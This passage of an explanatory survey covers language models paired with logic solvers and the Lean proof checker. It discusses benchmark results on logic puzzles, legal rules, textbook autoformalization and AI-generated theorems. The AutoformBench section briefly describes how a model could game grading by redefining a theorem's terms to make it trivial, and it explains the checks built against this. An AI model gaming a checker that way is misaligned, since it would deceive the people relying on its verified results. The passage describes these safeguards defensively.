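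Logic-LM and LINC, both from 2023, are well-known early examples of this design. Logic-LM sends the solver's feedback to the model, which revises its translation. LINC translates the premises and conclusion into first-order logic, passes them to a theorem prover, and uses majority voting to reduce the effect of bad translations. Neither method reliably catches the mistake about Ben, because the reversed rule runs without an error message and the model may repeat the mistake in most of its translations, which would make the majority vote wrong too.

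With GPT-4, Logic-LM beat written reasoning by about 12 points on both ProofWriter and LogicalDeduction, a set of small logic puzzles. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model. The solver now added less than one point on average. On PrOntoQA every model scored 100% both ways, and on LogicalDeduction the solver made all four slightly worse. The models' written reasoning had become good enough to leave little room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also allowed only one translation per problem, with no revision or voting, which affected the result.

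The solver helped more on longer problems, which Wang and colleagues generated themselves.

| Reasoning steps | Solver's lead over written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Almost none |
| 6–9 | 5 points |
| 10–13 | 8 points |
| 14–17 | 14 points |

At 14 to 17 steps, the solver method kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had at one or two steps, and written reasoning kept 62.2%. Both methods started above 90%, so their accuracies at 14 to 17 steps were roughly 70–77% and 56–62%.

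A method with a sound solver can still lose accuracy through translation errors. Wang and colleagues found that the translations got worse as the problems grew, for instance because the model did not define and reuse its terms consistently. If it writes `lives_alone` in a fact and `living_alone` in a rule, the solver treats them as unrelated and the proof fails. So the formula pⁿ still gives a sense of scale, but n now counts statements to translate instead of rule applications. Using a solver therefore helps a lot when a proof applies the same few rules many times, because each rule has to be translated only once. It would help much less with an English version of ProLong, where each rule is needed about once.

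The comparison may understate the solver's lead. To remove badly worded problems, Wang and colleagues discarded any on which a language model's answer to the English version disagreed with the solver's answer to the formal version. This filter also removes well-worded problems that were too hard for the language model. On the other hand, when the solver couldn't read a translation, they used a random guess as its answer, which is right a third of the time.

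Translating a problem for a solver seems to demand less of a model than reasoning through it does. With a solver, open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters came close to GPT-5 on the standard tests. The smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1 failed completely because they kept working through the problem in English instead of translating it as instructed.

The gains can be large when there is very little to translate. Ansell and Toney-Wails (2026), in *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning*, had two small models play the board game Clue, in which players work out which three cards are hidden in an envelope. A hand-written program kept a table of who could hold each card. For example, if a player failed to disprove a suggestion, the program ruled out all three suggested cards for that player. No player identified all three hidden cards in six games without the table, but 94.5%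 of players did with it. When only some players had the table, the others improved almost as much, perhaps because they could watch well-informed opponents make suggestions that nobody could disprove.

### Rules from real law

Statutes are much harder to translate than test problems, because they are long and full of definitions and exceptions. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems about US federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model gets the rules and the facts of a case. It can answer directly or write a Prolog program that encodes both and let the interpreter work out the answer. For the tax problems, the rules alone are about 6,000 tokens long.

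The table gives the best result that any of eight models achieved on the hardest problems in each group.

| Problems | Measure | Direct answer | Prolog program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | Accuracy | 41.2% | 44.4% |
| Baggage fees | Accuracy | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| Tax, yes or no | Macro-F1 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Immigration appeals | Macro-F1 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Housing law, yes or no | Macro-F1 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

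Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on the two possible answers, so a model can't score well by always giving the more common one. Random guessing scores about 50 when both answers are equally common, so the best housing result (46.6 in the paper's abstract) is no better than guessing. Each group has only 28 to 80 problems, so small differences mean little, but Prolog clearly helped with baggage fees and not in every group.

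o3 scored 90.8% when the prompt included worked examples and 18.5% without them. All the baggage problems come with the same kind of policy, so the example programs probably supplied much of the translation, and o3 mainly had to add the facts of the new case.

Dou and colleagues also looked at problems that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the models most often encoded a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status, and about a third of the failures came from a wrong rule. Programming bugs were rare except in the immigration cases. Nearly all of these mistakes therefore happened before the solver started. With Prolog, the models more often produced a program that wouldn't run, where a direct answer would have been confidently wrong. A visible failure does less damage, which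 is an advantage that accuracy doesn't measure.

Training helped unevenly. Dou and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, on correct programs and then applied reinforcement learning. With worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on baggage fees rose from 16% to 60%. Without examples, it stayed below 1%. Its accuracy on tax calculations never reached 10% with any training or prompt. The model apparently got better at adapting programs but still could not write one from the text of a statute.

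Giving a model tools can work better than asking it for one complete translation. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) put the statute in a searchable file and let the model run Python for the arithmetic. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, improved from 30% to 60% on tax calculations. But Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%, and other open models also got worse while using far more tokens. Attempts longer than ten minutes were counted as wrong, so slowness may explain some of the drop. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

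### How often models translate correctly

In mathematics, researchers have measured the accuracy of translation on its own. György and colleagues argued in 2025 that a solver can't make up for an unreliable translator. They cited a translator that was right on 76% of statements like those in its training data and 46% of others.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested newer models on 227 statements from university textbooks. The model had to state each one in Lean without proving it. A translation compiles if Lean can make sense of it, which says nothing about whether it means the same as the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore had language models compare the two and accept only close matches. (For the last two rows, GPT-5.2 was the only judge.)

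| Translator | Compiles | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search and Lean's error messages | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

The last two models' true accuracy is probably higher than 83%. A closer review of their 54 rejected translations found only four real errors. In most of the other cases, GPT-5.2 had misjudged a correct translation or the textbook's own statement was faulty. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, though people auditing older systems agreed with about 96% of acceptances. If all the translations GPT-5.2 accepted were correct, about 94% of each model's translations were faithful. But Opus 5.5 did the first stage of the review, so it was partly judging its own work, and both models may have seen these textbooks in training.

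These figures aren't directly comparable with the 76% and 46%, which come from different statements and a different standard. Still, translation of textbook mathematics has clearly improved a great deal. The dangerous translations are those that compile but mean something different from the original, since Lean rejects any that don't compile. Human reviewers found that 54 of the 198 compiling translations by GPT-5.2 with tools were wrong (27%), compared with one of GPT-6 Astra's 214.

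One of those errors is hard to spot without knowing a convention in Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. The original statement was that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The translation looks word-for-word, but Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix then meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity, so the translated statement is false.

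Lean's feedback can make such errors more common, because a model that keeps editing until its translation compiles can end up with a valid statement that means something different from the original. When Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages, the share of translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points were translations that the judges rejected.

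Textbook theorems are unusually precise, so these results are close to a best case. The DeonticBench errors are a better guide to what happens with rules written for people.

### Proposing a proof and letting Lean check it

Solvers find derivations themselves, which works well for definite clauses. Most of mathematics has far too many possible steps for a simple search, and a learned system is most useful there. It predicts which steps are promising, and a proof checker determines whether they are valid.

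*Gödel's Poetry*, a 2025 proof-writing system, illustrates the stages with the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) uses one model to translate the claim into Lean, a program to confirm that the translation compiles, a second model to judge whether it keeps the meaning, and a third to write the proof. A short proof could look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
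    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines are the statement. The next two use the assumptions to write m as a + a and n as b + b. The last line gives a + b as half of m + n, and `omega`, a hand-built procedure for arithmetic, confirms this.

The search for such a proof resembles backward chaining. Lean keeps a list of goals that remain to be proved. The model proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it with an error message or replaces the current goal with whatever is still missing. If the model had proposed a instead of a + b in the last line, Lean would have reported that it could not show m + n = a + a. The model can then try another step, or go back and try a different approach. The proof is finished when no goals are left. A poor model may search forever, but Lean will not accept an invalid step.

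AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind presented in 2024, used reinforcement learning to get better at this kind of search. Together with AlphaGeometry, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. György and colleagues accept that such a system is fully reliable when its input is already formal. If the learning goes badly, the system gets slower but does not give wrong answers.

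Newer systems often write a whole proof, read the error messages and revise it. Revision raised the share of competition problems that *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) solved only from 88.1% to 90.4%, but it helps much more on longer proofs. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave models 341 theorems from advanced courses and textbooks, already stated in Lean by human experts. On the 230 tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 71% when it could run Lean and search Mathlib, and 2.6% when it had to submit one proof without either. In a smaller experiment on 72 tasks, removing its access to Lean but leaving its files and search tools reduced its successes from about 43 to 4.

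Its unaided reasoning was not necessarily wrong 97% of the time, because Lean rejects a proof over a misremembered name in Mathlib, and ProofGrid showed how much a strict checker can lower a score. But these models clearly depend on the checker both while they work and at the end.

GPT-6 Astra did best on AutoformBench, proving 281 of its 341 theorems. About 94% of the code behind its proofs was supporting definitions and lemmas missing from Mathlib. A mistake in one of these can't lead to a false result, because the experts had already set the final statement and everything it refers to. Access to the textbook's own proof hardly mattered. Claude Opus 5 proved 204 theorems with the book and 200 without it.

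A model could make a theorem trivial by redefining one of the words in it. To guard against such loopholes, Arnal and colleagues use a grading program that copies the model's work into a fresh workspace, confirms that it proves exactly the original statement, and allows only approved axioms. A second, independently written checker then repeats the check.

### AI-generated theorems of late 2026

First Proof relied on human referees, but OpenAI has also published many results, a large share of them with proofs in Lean, and several of the results settle famous questions.

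- **The Fourier transform** splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal of n numbers, the standard method takes about n log n steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue from October, includes an exact method that takes fewer.
- **The polynomial Hirsch conjecture** is about shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that one can get between any two corners along at most n − d edges, where n is the number of faces and d the dimension. (A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart.) As Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains, Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and researchers then asked whether some polynomial in n and d would be enough. OpenAI proved in November that none is. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial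 Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that Lean checked the proof. The simplex method, a standard tool for optimization, moves from corner to corner along edges, so no version of it can be fast on every problem.
- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis** held that reasoning with "or" and "not" takes exponential time at some fixed minimum rate. OpenAI disproved it in October and released a Lean version. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, notes that this neither proves that P equals NP nor provides a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

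In September, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, checked in Lean, three decades after Wiles proved it on paper.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, however long the proof is, whoever or whatever wrote it, and whether or not anyone understands it. This guarantee depends only on the checker, whose core is deliberately small, and on the computer that runs it. Someone who wants to be sure of the Hirsch result only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether they match what mathematicians mean by faces, corners and paths, rather than follow 57 pages of argument.

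Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. A statement can be so badly wrong that it is easy to prove. Suppose someone added the assumption "m is less than 0" to the theorem that the sum of two even natural numbers, m and n, is even. No natural number is less than 0, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that m + n is even and also a proof that it is odd. Zhang and colleagues found several translations with assumptions that could never hold. When one model both states and proves a theorem, a quick proof may therefore be a sign that the statement is wrong.

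A proof checker also verifies only what someone has formalized. On December 4, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is the ordinary sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also assert that there are infinitely many. The October collection came with a warning that some of the results without Lean proofs could have problems.

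### Whether this counts as learned deduction

One view is that these systems have learned the hard part of proving theorems, which is finding the proof. Programs have routinely checked proofs for decades, but no hand-written program came close to finding a proof of the Hirsch result. The network learned from data which lemmas to aim for and how to get out of dead ends. People work in a similar way when they have an idea first and verify it line by line afterwards. On this view, it doesn't matter that the guarantee comes from the proof checker, because the combined system produces new theorems and no invalid proofs.

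Critics such as György and colleagues reply that the guarantee applies only after the problem has been translated into formal language, so the system still needs a flawless translator. They add that a formal language designed by people may limit what the system can do, and that outside mathematics there are few examples of translation to learn from.

Both sides describe the same systems accurately, but the critics' point matters more when people have to trust more translations. A famous conjecture needs only one formal statement, which many experts will read. Even a translator that is often wrong would be good enough, since the experts can correct the statement before anyone relies on it. An insurer that handles thousands of claims a day can't have an expert check each translation.

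The insurer could have experts translate the policy once and leave only the facts of each claim to the model. The tax problems in DeonticBench come from an older dataset that worked this way, with the whole statute already in Prolog. Using an expert translation would prevent the model from encoding the wrong rule. But in 42% to 52% of the tax calculations that all three models got wrong, the model had the right rule and got a fact about the person wrong.
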